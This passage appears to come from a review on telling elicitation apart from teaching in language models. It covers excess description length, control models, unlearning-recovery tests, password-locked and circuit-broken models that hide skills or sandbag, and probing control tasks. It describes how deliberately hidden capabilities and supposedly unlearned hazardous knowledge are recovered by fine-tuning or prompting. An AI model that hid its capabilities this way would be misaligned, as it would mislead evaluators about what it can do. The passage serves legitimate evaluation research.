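Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models of learning. In the simplest, the answers are random. With *k* equally likely options, a model needs log2(*k*) bits per answer both during and after training, so EDL is zero. This assumes the model stays well calibrated. If it memorises the training answers and becomes overconfident about new ones, its test loss rises and EDL can be negative.

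For the phone book, EDL depends on the test. It is zero if the model is tested on the numbers of new people. If the training and test questions are instead drawn at random, with repeats, from the same 1,000 names, each number the model learns helps whenever that name comes up again. With enough examples, EDL then approaches the full 23,250 bits.

This second version is an instance of their coverage model. A task has *K* concepts, each example concerns one of them at random, and seeing a concept once lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. If *u* = *n*/*K*, the expected EDL is approximately

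EDL ≈ *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *u*)e^(−*u*)]

For 100 concepts worth 2.5 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 50 | 23 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 179 | 134 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 1,000 | 250 bits | 0.25 bits |

Early examples contribute little because the model still fails on most of the test. EDL per example rises as the model sees more of the concepts, then falls once most new examples repeat familiar ones. It peaks at about 1.79*K* examples, when the model has yet to see about 17% of the concepts. A researcher whose smallest training set had 200 examples would see only the decline and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

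Learning an answer format can cause the same mistake. Suppose the steady learner must also learn to begin each answer with a set phrase. The phrase adds 5 bits on each of the first two examples and nothing after that, for a total of 10 bits. EDL per example is then 10/*n* + 0.00125*n* bits, which falls from about 1 bit at 10 examples to 0.22 at about 90, then rises to 1.26 at 1,000. Up to about 90 examples, the curve looks like elicitation, but the model has mostly learned the phrase. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

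A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of questions reduces the average loss by only πΔ. A model can therefore thoroughly learn a dangerous skill that matters for one question in a hundred while EDL barely changes. An evaluator interested in that skill should measure EDL on questions that require it.

### How much a yes-or-no label can convey

Another toy model is meant to explain how a single example can elicit a capability. A learner considers *m* equally likely hypotheses about the task, and one example rules out all but one of them. Donoway and colleagues claim that the mutual information between the example's label and the right hypothesis can then be as large as log2(*m*) bits, even if the label is only yes or no.

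Mutual information is the average amount of information one quantity gives about another, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so on average it gives at most 1 bit about the hypothesis, however many hypotheses there are.

A yes-or-no label can convey more than one bit if it is surprising. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and only one predicts "yes". A "yes" then has probability 1/1,024, so it carries 10 bits and identifies the hypothesis. A "no" rules out one hypothesis and carries about 0.0014 bits. The average is only about 0.011 bits because "yes" is so rare.

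The formal proposition in the same work does not support the stronger claim. It assumes that exactly one hypothesis fits the observed answer and that every possible answer fits the same number of hypotheses. There are then as many possible answers as hypotheses, so a yes-or-no label could distinguish only two hypotheses. The appendix accordingly gives the example's contribution to EDL as the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

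The mistake has little effect on the account of elicitation. Language models' responses are rarely just yes or no, and a worked solution of 50 words at 2 bits per word carries 100 bits, which is more than enough to indicate which of a model's existing skills a task requires.

### Measuring the two signatures

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to real models. According to Donoway and colleagues, the companion experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

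As predicted, EDL per token in elicitation fell steadily as the training set grew, while in teaching it rose at first. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the questions, EDL fell to nearly zero. A model can train just as much on shuffled labels, so EDL cannot simply measure the amount of training.

In another experiment, researchers first taught a model multiplication through operator notation, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and related training turned a rising curve into a falling one. This is the best evidence for the criterion because the researchers knew which model had already learned the skill, without having to infer it from the curve.

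*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when a small adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning, based on the number of bits absorbed per trained parameter. Adapters began to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, but only above 1 bit per parameter in teaching. An adapter with 100,000 parameters would therefore begin to fall behind after absorbing about 1,000 to 10,000 bits in elicitation and more than 100,000 bits in teaching.

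The limit for teaching is close to estimates of what parameters can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, while Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. The limit for elicitation is harder to explain. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, an adapter holds 20 to 200 times less than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, so it is far from full. Perhaps an adapter needs a minimum number of parameters to steer a model, however little it has to store. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question, which is a reason not to rely on the thresholds for tasks outside the experiments.

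Other evidence supports the idea that the information a task requires depends on the model as well as the data. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters, compressed them, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in held-out loss. The file size for the same dataset differed between base models, and the ranking of datasets by file size could also change. Neither the length of the training data nor the size of the improvement determined the file size.

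They also found that training can store much more in an adapter than the useful part. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with the reasoning for other questions, which reduced its GSM8K score from 77.6% to 23.7%. After heavy compression, the same adapter raised the score to 82.9%. Anyone who tested just the uncompressed adapter would have concluded that the training had only damaged the model. Some of the recovery came from compression making the adapter's change to the model smaller, but rescaling the adapter did not reproduce all of it.

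### Cheap is not the same as old

The teaching experiment shows that prior knowledge lets a model learn a task with little training. The criterion depends on the converse, that learning a task with little training is a sign of prior knowledge, which does not follow from the experiment.

The door code is the simplest counterexample. A model that trains on the code once has an EDL of about 13.3 bits if the test asks for the same code. All of it comes from the first example, so EDL per example falls from the beginning, as it does in elicitation, even though the model could not have known the code before training. In the toy model, 13.3 bits select one of 10,000 hypotheses, whether those are skills the model already has or numbers it has never associated with that door.

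A well-locked skill can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model can program but has been trained to give correct code a probability of only one in 1,000 when the password is missing, a loss of about 10 bits. During fine-tuning, the loss on held-out questions stays there for 200 examples, then suddenly drops to 0.5 bits as the lock gives way. EDL is then about 1,900 bits, more than the steady learner absorbed. It is zero for training sets that stop before the drop, so EDL per example rises before it falls. Both the amount and the curve would suggest that fine-tuning taught the skill, although the model already had it. Researchers such as Hofstätter and colleagues have built models with hidden capabilities, so one can test how hard real locks are to remove.

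Low EDL is much better evidence of elicitation when there is good reason to think that no short program could do the task alone. Ten bits cannot contain the solutions to thousands of varied programming problems, so a model that solves them after absorbing only ten bits must have supplied most of what it needed. A defender of EDL could also argue, with some force, that the door code is too narrow to count as a capability, since learning one code hardly changes the average loss on a test that covers a thousand different doors. This defense depends on the task being complex, which EDL does not measure, although task complexity does, at least in principle.

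Even then, a model might supply only general knowledge that makes a new skill easy to learn, without already having the skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied this by withholding skills during training. Their chess models learned to predict moves from human games but received no training signal for replies to check, which make up about 7% of positions. The models still read those replies as part of the game text. Marosi and Antal later restored the signal and measured how much training the models needed to reach a set level of skill.

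Starting from the best checkpoint of each run, the models used at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the training tokens that a new model of the same size needed. The range is 3.1% to 7.5% including the 50 preliminary steps that restored the optimiser's internal state, which contained none of the withheld replies. These figures count tokens, not bits absorbed, but they show how few tokens a model can need for a skill in which it had never been directly trained.

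To test whether the models had become faster learners in general, Marosi and Antal created a false rule by scrambling the move labels. A new model needed almost the same amount of training for the true rule as for the false one. The experienced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training for the false rule as for the true one, so what they had learned from other positions helped specifically with replying to check.

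It is debatable whether restoring the signal taught these models a skill or elicited one. In positions with at least two legal replies, the top-ranked legal reply of a model with 64 million parameters matched the human's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. But the first model still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. It had learned a lot about which replies were good without learning to rule out illegal ones, and the extra training mostly added that ability.

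Marosi and Antal removed the skill from some chess models, either by withdrawing the training signal after the models had learned the skill or by deliberately training them to forget it. When the full signal was restored, models that had never received it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as these models did, though even that was a small number. The difference was less reliable for a grammar skill in models trained on web text, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, perhaps because the skill had been removed less completely.

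A model also needs less training to learn a new skill as it improves at other things. In one experiment, two models with 7 billion parameters received no training signal for the capitals of countries. To learn the capitals from three successive checkpoints, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that training from scratch required, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. If the number of bits absorbed follows a similar pattern, a fixed threshold would classify the same lesson as teaching early in a model's training and as elicitation later. The training needed to learn a false rule of equal difficulty would be a better standard than a fixed threshold, because the model has no head start on the false rule at any stage. In the final model of one run, a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as much training as the true one.

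Someone assessing misuse may only need to know that a skill is easy to get from a model, whether or not the model already had it. But EDL, like program length, does not measure how hard the information is to obtain.

### Limits and the six cases

Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm and that their toy models are simple. They also note that EDL measures how well a model predicts answers, which may improve through understanding, memorisation or accidental regularities in the data.

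The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no list of correct answers to send. If she and Bob shared their random seeds, Bob could generate the same attempts as Alice, and she would only have to send the rewards. But the model does not predict its own rewards, so there is no comparable loss curve from which to calculate EDL. Donoway and colleagues say that extending the theory to reinforcement learning needs further work. The gap is considerable because much of the dispute over elicitation concerns reinforcement learning.

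| Case | EDL | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | Low if fine-tuning removes the lock quickly, high if it does not | Elicitation or teaching |
| Phone book | Zero on new names, up to 23,250 bits on the same names | Nothing learned, or teaching |
| Door code | About 13.3 bits, all from the first example | Elicitation, wrongly |
| Answer key | Undefined for a prompt | None |
| Grammar book | Undefined for a prompt | None |
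| Blank computer | Undefined without training | None |

Typing the password unlocks the skill without training the model, so the skill has no EDL in that case. One could extend the measure to worked examples in a prompt by having Alice and Bob add each answer to the prompt instead of training on it. The rest of the calculation would stay the same.

This would not deal with the answer key or the grammar book, because EDL counts only the information in the answers Bob receives, not in the questions. If every training question came with an answer key, a model would need only a few bits to learn to copy from it, and its EDL would be low, as if it had already known the answers. To avoid this, the measure would have to count the text of the questions as well.

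## Comparison with models and facts where the answer is known

A model can learn a short new fact, such as a door code, or unlock a skill it already had from very little information, so excess description length cannot distinguish these cases. A more direct test is to apply the same intervention to a second model known to lack the capability. If a password makes one model write good code but does nothing for a model that never learned to program, the password cannot have contained the skill. An answer key might instead raise both models' scores equally, and then the first model's gain is no evidence that it already knew the answers.

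### The counterfactual criterion

By this criterion, a gain counts as elicitation so far as the intervention could not have produced it in a model that lacked the capability. If the second model serves as the control, then

elicited gain = (gain of the target model) − (gain of the control model under the same intervention)

The formula is a reconstruction. Researchers often make this kind of comparison, but the studies described below do not state the subtraction in this form. Economists use a similar subtraction, called difference in differences, to estimate the effects of policies.

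In this invented example, an evaluator fine-tunes two models on 50 chemistry questions and tests them on 1,000 others, each with four answer options.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Control | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

The elicited gain is 25 points. The control often wrote an essay instead of choosing an option, so it began below the 25% that guessing would give. Learning to choose an option accounts for 15 points of the control's gain, and chemistry learned from the 50 questions accounts for the other 10.

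The subtraction assumes that the training would have helped the target in the same ways and by the same amounts. If the target already chose an option every time, it had nothing to gain from learning the format, and the evaluator should subtract only 10 points, leaving an elicited gain of 40. A target that starts at 90% causes a different problem, because it can gain at most 10 points however much the intervention would have taught another model.

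### Training on some facts and testing on others

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. A model that stops giving these facts may have lost them or only be withholding them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by a counterfactual. For example, if the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards would have been the same either way, apart from random variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is then zero.

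Deeb and Roger test indirectly whether unlearning has removed facts from a model. They split the supposedly unlearned facts into two sets, T and V, chosen so that the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, then train the model on T and test it on V. This training can undo a general tendency to withhold answers without teaching the model the facts in V. If accuracy on V rises well above chance, the model must still have held those facts.

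Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The questions covered academic subjects, hazardous science, and the years of major twentieth-century events. Models that had gone through any of three unlearning methods and were then trained on T scored at least 88% as high on V as the original model did after the same training, so most of the information was still in them.

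For these facts, Deeb and Roger relied on independence instead of a control model, which would have had to be a capable model that had never read about the twentieth century. They did run a control for a fourth set of facts, the birth years of invented people. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Guessing would give 25%, and the best of several training runs tends to be slightly higher, so the control learned almost nothing about V from T.

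For the invented people, the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score on V divided by the original model's, was high for one unlearning method but below 35% for the other two. Guessing would give a rate of 25% if the original model answered everything correctly. Those two methods may therefore have removed most of the birth years, or hidden them in a way that training on T does not undo.

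Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birth years, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half not to output some people's birth years while still outputting others. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%. The test can therefore recover facts that a model has been trained to suppress selectively, though Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network.

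Sometimes very little training is enough to restore a model's accuracy after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning had left a model with 29.9% accuracy on hazardous biology questions. Fine-tuning it on five examples from the material it was supposed to keep raised this to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. Five such examples cannot contain the answers to the more than a thousand questions in the test.

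An older test measures how much training a model needs to relearn the removed facts. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many training steps would indicate that the facts were gone. The idea behind the test has some support. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a model pretrained on filtered data was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. But models that lack the same knowledge can also differ in how much training they need to learn it. In *DETER* (2026), researchers filtered a subject out of a model's pretraining data and also trained the model, during pretraining, to resist learning it. This model needed more than twice as much fine-tuning on medical text as a model that had only the filtering. Most of the difference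 is probably resistance to learning, since filtering had already removed the documents. Such resistance is also a problem for excess description length.

### Whether the facts are independent

If T does help a model guess V, the test will indicate hidden knowledge where there is none. Feng and colleagues checked this on TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark about 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have learned anything about these authors. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about them still significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions.

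Phi-1.5 serves as a control model, so its gain has to be subtracted from the gain of any unlearned model on the same questions. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For instance, the invented biographies may follow patterns, or the correct options may read differently from the wrong ones. The benchmark also has ten questions about each author, so a split that put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets would also produce a gain.

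Real facts are connected in more substantial ways. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) treats a model's knowledge as a network of linked facts, from which it may be possible to infer a fact that unlearning has removed. Suppose a model no longer gives a scientist's year of birth but can still state that she won a prize in 1950, on her fortieth birthday. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the year of birth is still in the weights, because the weights would have been different if she had been born a year later. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for most of the models it tested, questions requiring several steps of reasoning recovered more unlearned facts than direct questions.

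The test format also affects how much accuracy appears to recover. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to roughly their original accuracy when they took the most probable letter from A to D as the model's answer. Accuracy did not return to that level when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for one of the unlearning methods. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore be a recovered ability to pick letters. A control would reveal this only if it were given the same training and tested in the same format.

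### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues built the locked skill in the six cases by fine-tuning models with 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

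Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, a few hundred demonstrations were needed. One reason may be that an answer letter carries at most 2 bits of information, far fewer than a worked solution.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. After training on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Adding more solutions of the same quality did not close the gap. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that solved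 so few problems that there were too few correct answers to reinforce.

The weak model's training provides a rough control. To get the weak model, Pythia-1B, to attempt the tasks at all, they trained it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems (about 380 for code). It remained weak, while one demonstration could unlock the 7-billion-parameter model. However, the two models differ in much more than the hidden skill, so this comparison doesn't show how much a single demonstration would teach a 7-billion-parameter model that had never learned to program.

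Prompting and fine-tuning can each succeed where the other fails. On MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt was sometimes not enough, while fine-tuning usually closed the gap. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral, an open model. In the circuit-broken versions, training had disrupted the model's internal activity on the hidden subject as well as its answers. Each kind had a base version and an instruct version, which was also trained to follow instructions.

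| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
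| Intervening on attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

An evaluator who relied on worked examples would have found the skill in the locked base model and missed most of it in the circuit-broken one. One who relied on full fine-tuning would have made the opposite mistake. Fine-tuning results also varied by up to about 17 points across five runs.

### From hidden facts to natural skills

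Deeb and Roger say their test does not extend to capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to find two sets of coding problems where practice on one does not help with the other. Experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a partial solution. They locked a single model on both code and mathematics and found that demonstrations from one also helped to restore the other. This generally worked even when each subject had its own password. Solved mathematics problems contain little about programming, so the recovered programming skill must have come mostly from the model. But the method requires the same mechanism to hide both skills, and a real model may fail at each for different reasons.

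The elicited gain also depends on how much related knowledge the control has. Marosi and Antal's chess models needed very little training to learn a withheld skill because they already had so much other knowledge of the game. A control like this would gain nearly as much from the training as a model that already had the skill, so the elicited gain would be close to zero. A control with no chess knowledge would learn little from the same training, and the elicited gain would be large.

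Locks that researchers deliberately train into models may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locks depend on a simple condition and that the hidden skill is especially prominent, because they trained the model to perform well whenever the password appeared. In a toy task where models apply a series of functions to four digits, models trained from scratch in the locked state needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's poor answers raised scores slightly. Those answers were no better than the locked model's own, so the training seems to have disrupted the lock.

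Deeb and Roger found a difference in the other direction. Two of their unlearning methods seemed to work much better on birth years the model had learned in fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. Results from artificial cases can therefore make natural hidden knowledge look either easier or harder to recover than it is. They are useful for showing that a method can fail, but not for reliably estimating how many demonstrations an ordinary model would need.

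### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study the internal states of language models have had a very similar dispute about probes, which are small classifiers they train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from those states. If a probe succeeds, the model may already represent the property, or the probe itself may have learned the task.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the model and changes the task. Its control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have represented these labels in advance, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and measures it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

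| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large network learns arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its success is weak evidence that ELMo contains the relevant information. This low selectivity is not evidence that ELMo lacks the information either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about low selectivity in general.

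Hewitt and Liang also used a control model, a network with the same word vectors as ELMo but untrained layers above them. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Their explanation is that the probe could rely on individual words in the untrained network, where they were easier to identify, while in ELMo it had to use something closer to grammar.

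Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the model's internal states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. For ELMo's first layer, the real labels took 85,000 bits and the random control labels took 470,000, although the accuracies were fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%). For the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but those labels still took more bits. The prequential code from the previous section gave similar results. Bit counts and controls work well together because a bit count has no baseline of its own, and the control provides one.

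Random labels are a less reliable control when the model itself is good at learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt as the probe and reached 74.5% accuracy on the random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that all success on a random task comes from the probe. A capable model may help the probe learn arbitrary associations that the model could not have known beforehand.

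Control tasks are still used with recent models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when transplanted. Success rates vary with position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

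### Finding a matched control

The ideal control lacks the capability in question but otherwise matches the target, including in general knowledge and familiarity with the test. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, came close by building both the target and the control themselves. They trained small language models on two sets of invented facts, then trained the same starting models again on the same data with one set left out. The models trained without that set show what successful unlearning of it should look like.

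The comparison showed that a common way of judging unlearning can miss knowledge a model has kept. Many unlearned models closely matched the control on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases, their loss was on average about 4 bits lower than the level for facts they had never learned, so they still had some of the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should compare unlearned models with retrained ones instead of relying on outputs alone.

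A control can also show that what looks like hidden knowledge is something else. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), unlearned versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, got 13% of the removed questions wrong in their original form but right in every variant. A model retrained without the data did the same on 26% of them, so this pattern alone is not evidence of a latent capability. The main experiments found no sign of hidden knowledge. In a further experiment that shuffled the answer options during training, the figures on one benchmark were 25% after unlearning and 6% after retraining without the data, so the comparison can also point towards hidden knowledge.

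Even a carefully built control is only one of many possible controls. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss shifted by at most 1.3 bits for nine in ten facts, and by at most 4.2 bits for the same share in the noisiest family of models. Evaluators would have to average over many facts or several controls to detect a small elicited gain.

All of Yang and Yeung's models had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Retraining a leading commercial model for every capability of interest would be far too expensive, so evaluators will usually have to accept a rougher match. One candidate is a model pretrained on filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and aimed to keep general knowledge comparable. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so a filtered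 model may still know some of what the filter was meant to remove.

### The six cases

| Case | Control | Control's gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | A similar model that never learned to program | None from the password | Elicitation |
| Phone book | A similar model | Same as the target's | Not elicitation |
| Door code | A similar model | Same as the target's | Not elicitation |
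| Answer key | A model that can read the key but knows no chemistry | At least as large as the target's | Not elicitation |
| Grammar book | Depends on the capability | Large or none | Depends on the control |
| Blank computer | Another blank computer | Same as the target's | Not elicitation |

The criterion classifies every clear case correctly if the control is well chosen. It handles the door code better than sampling budgets or excess description length, because the code is equally new to every model, so the two gains cancel. It also works when an auditor unlocks the skill with demonstrations instead of the password, as long as the control trains on the same demonstrations.

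A badly chosen control can reverse these verdicts. A model too weak to copy from an answer key would gain nothing from it, and the formula would then count the target's whole gain as elicitation. The same would happen if the control for the blank computer were a machine that could not run programs. Both controls lack the capability under test, but they also lack the ability to use the intervention.

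As with task complexity, teaching and supplying look the same by this criterion until the evaluator removes the intervention and tests again.

For the grammar book, choosing a control means choosing which capability to test. If the capability is translating Kalamang, the control could be another model with the same general abilities, because Gemini 1.5 had no prior ability to translate Kalamang. That model would improve as much with the book, so none of Gemini's gain would count as elicitation. If the capability is learning a language from a description, the control must be a model that can read English but cannot learn this way. It would improve little, so nearly all of Gemini's gain would count as elicitation.

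## Learning from a prompt or recognising a known task

A control model can show that a prompt drew on something the target model already had, but not how the target model used the prompt. A model that improves after reading worked examples may have learned the task from them, or it may already have been able to do the task and used the examples only to identify which task the user wanted. Researchers call the improvement in-context learning in both cases.

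### Prediction as an average over known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* how a model could improve this way without learning anything new. Documents tend to keep to one subject and form, so a model that predicts them well must infer from the early sentences what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can infer that a nationality follows each name and continue with "Polish".

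In the mathematical version, the model has a stock of known tasks, each with an initial probability. Its prediction is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over the known tasks, and p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(task) × p(prompt | task). This is Bayes' rule. The model averages the predictions of all the tasks, and a task counts for more if it was common in pretraining and fits the prompt well.

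Examples can shift the weights quickly. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one changes by a factor of about exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average log probability per example under the wrong task minus that under the right one. If *r* is −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong task's relative weight to about 0.7% of what it was.

Prompts don't resemble pretraining documents. For example, no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the model's most probable answer is still the best one, provided each example separates the right task from the others by more than the noise this mismatch adds. Their proof also assumes the prompt's task is among the known tasks.

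The account therefore describes task recognition, in which the model shifts weight among tasks it can already do. Task learning would mean acquiring a mapping from inputs to answers that is not among those tasks.

Suppose a task is a rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of 16 inputs, and a model has already learned eight such rules, each equally likely to be the correct one. An example is most informative when half of the remaining rules assign its input a 0 and half assign it a 1. Three such examples reduce the eight rules to four, then two, then one. The prompt has then provided 3 bits of information, and the model can label the other 13 inputs correctly.

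If each of the 16 inputs is arbitrarily labelled 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible labellings. Three examples leave 8,192 of them, and exactly half of these give a 1 for any input not yet shown, so the model can still only guess. Determining the labelling takes all 16 labels, or 16 bits, which leaves no inputs to predict.

Real language models only approximate this ideal. If a Bayesian predictor gives the next coin toss a 70% chance of heads, it must also give the following toss a 70% chance, on average over the outcomes it predicts for the next toss. This rule is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate it in settings where a Bayesian learner must obey it.

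### Random, abstract and flipped labels

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models did about as well when the worked examples had random labels as when they had correct ones. For example, a review that called a film great might be labelled "negative". The finding suggests that the models used the examples mainly to identify which task to do.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested how far this holds on 16 classification datasets, covering subjects such as sentiment and toxicity, and three families of models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as 0 and 1, whose meanings they reassigned at random for every prompt. With random labels, the model has only the general look of the inputs and labels to go on, so any success must come from recognising the task.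 With abstract labels and no instructions, the model has to use the pairing of inputs with labels.

Performance with random labels was clearly above chance even in the smallest models, with the smallest GPT-3 model beating guessing by about 10 points when given eight examples. Larger models and more examples didn't improve this performance much, but they sharply improved performance with abstract labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples with abstract labels to match their performance with correct labels, while small models improved little however many examples they received. Min and colleagues had worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples, where random labels still reduce performance only slightly.

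Pan and colleagues interpret the rise as task learning, but the amount learned may be tiny. A model that can already tell a good review from a bad one only has to learn which symbol means "good", which takes 1 bit. With three classes, identifying the right one of six possible assignments takes about 2.6 bits. The experiment shows that large models use the pairings, but a model may also need them to choose among rules it can already apply, as in the example with eight rules.

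The Bayesian formula explains much of this pattern. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its ordinary meaning rather than the opposite, and assigns each label a 90% chance of following whichever meaning applies. Each label that contradicts the ordinary meaning then shifts the odds ninefold toward the opposite one. Random labels contradict the ordinary meaning only about half the time, so the shifts cancel and the original odds remain. If an experimenter flips every label, the ordinary meaning still leads by 1,000 to 729 after three examples, but the opposite meaning leads by more than six to one after four. With abstract symbols, the odds start even, so one example should give odds of nine to one. The small models that failed with 32 abstract examples fell far short of this ideal.

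Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because the model has to give answers that contradict what it knows. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which a model reads a series of steps and judges whether they lead back to the starting point. When the labels were flipped, so that the correct answer was "No" if the steps led back and "Yes" if they didn't, the model did very poorly with prompting alone, as Kossen and colleagues had reported in 2023. It did much better with fine-tuning.

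Other recent results vary with the model and the task. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small language models cannot flip their labels. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including some with under 1.5 billion parameters, gained from flipped examples on reading comprehension tasks. These findings may be compatible, since a model can gain from flipped examples without reversing most of its answers.

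*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports the Bayesian explanation more directly. It fitted a belief-updating formula to a model's behaviour on financial news with flipped sentiment labels. On held-out cases, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour. Getting a model to follow the flipped labels took many more examples than getting it to adopt a persona, as expected if the model starts with a strong prior for the labels' ordinary meanings.

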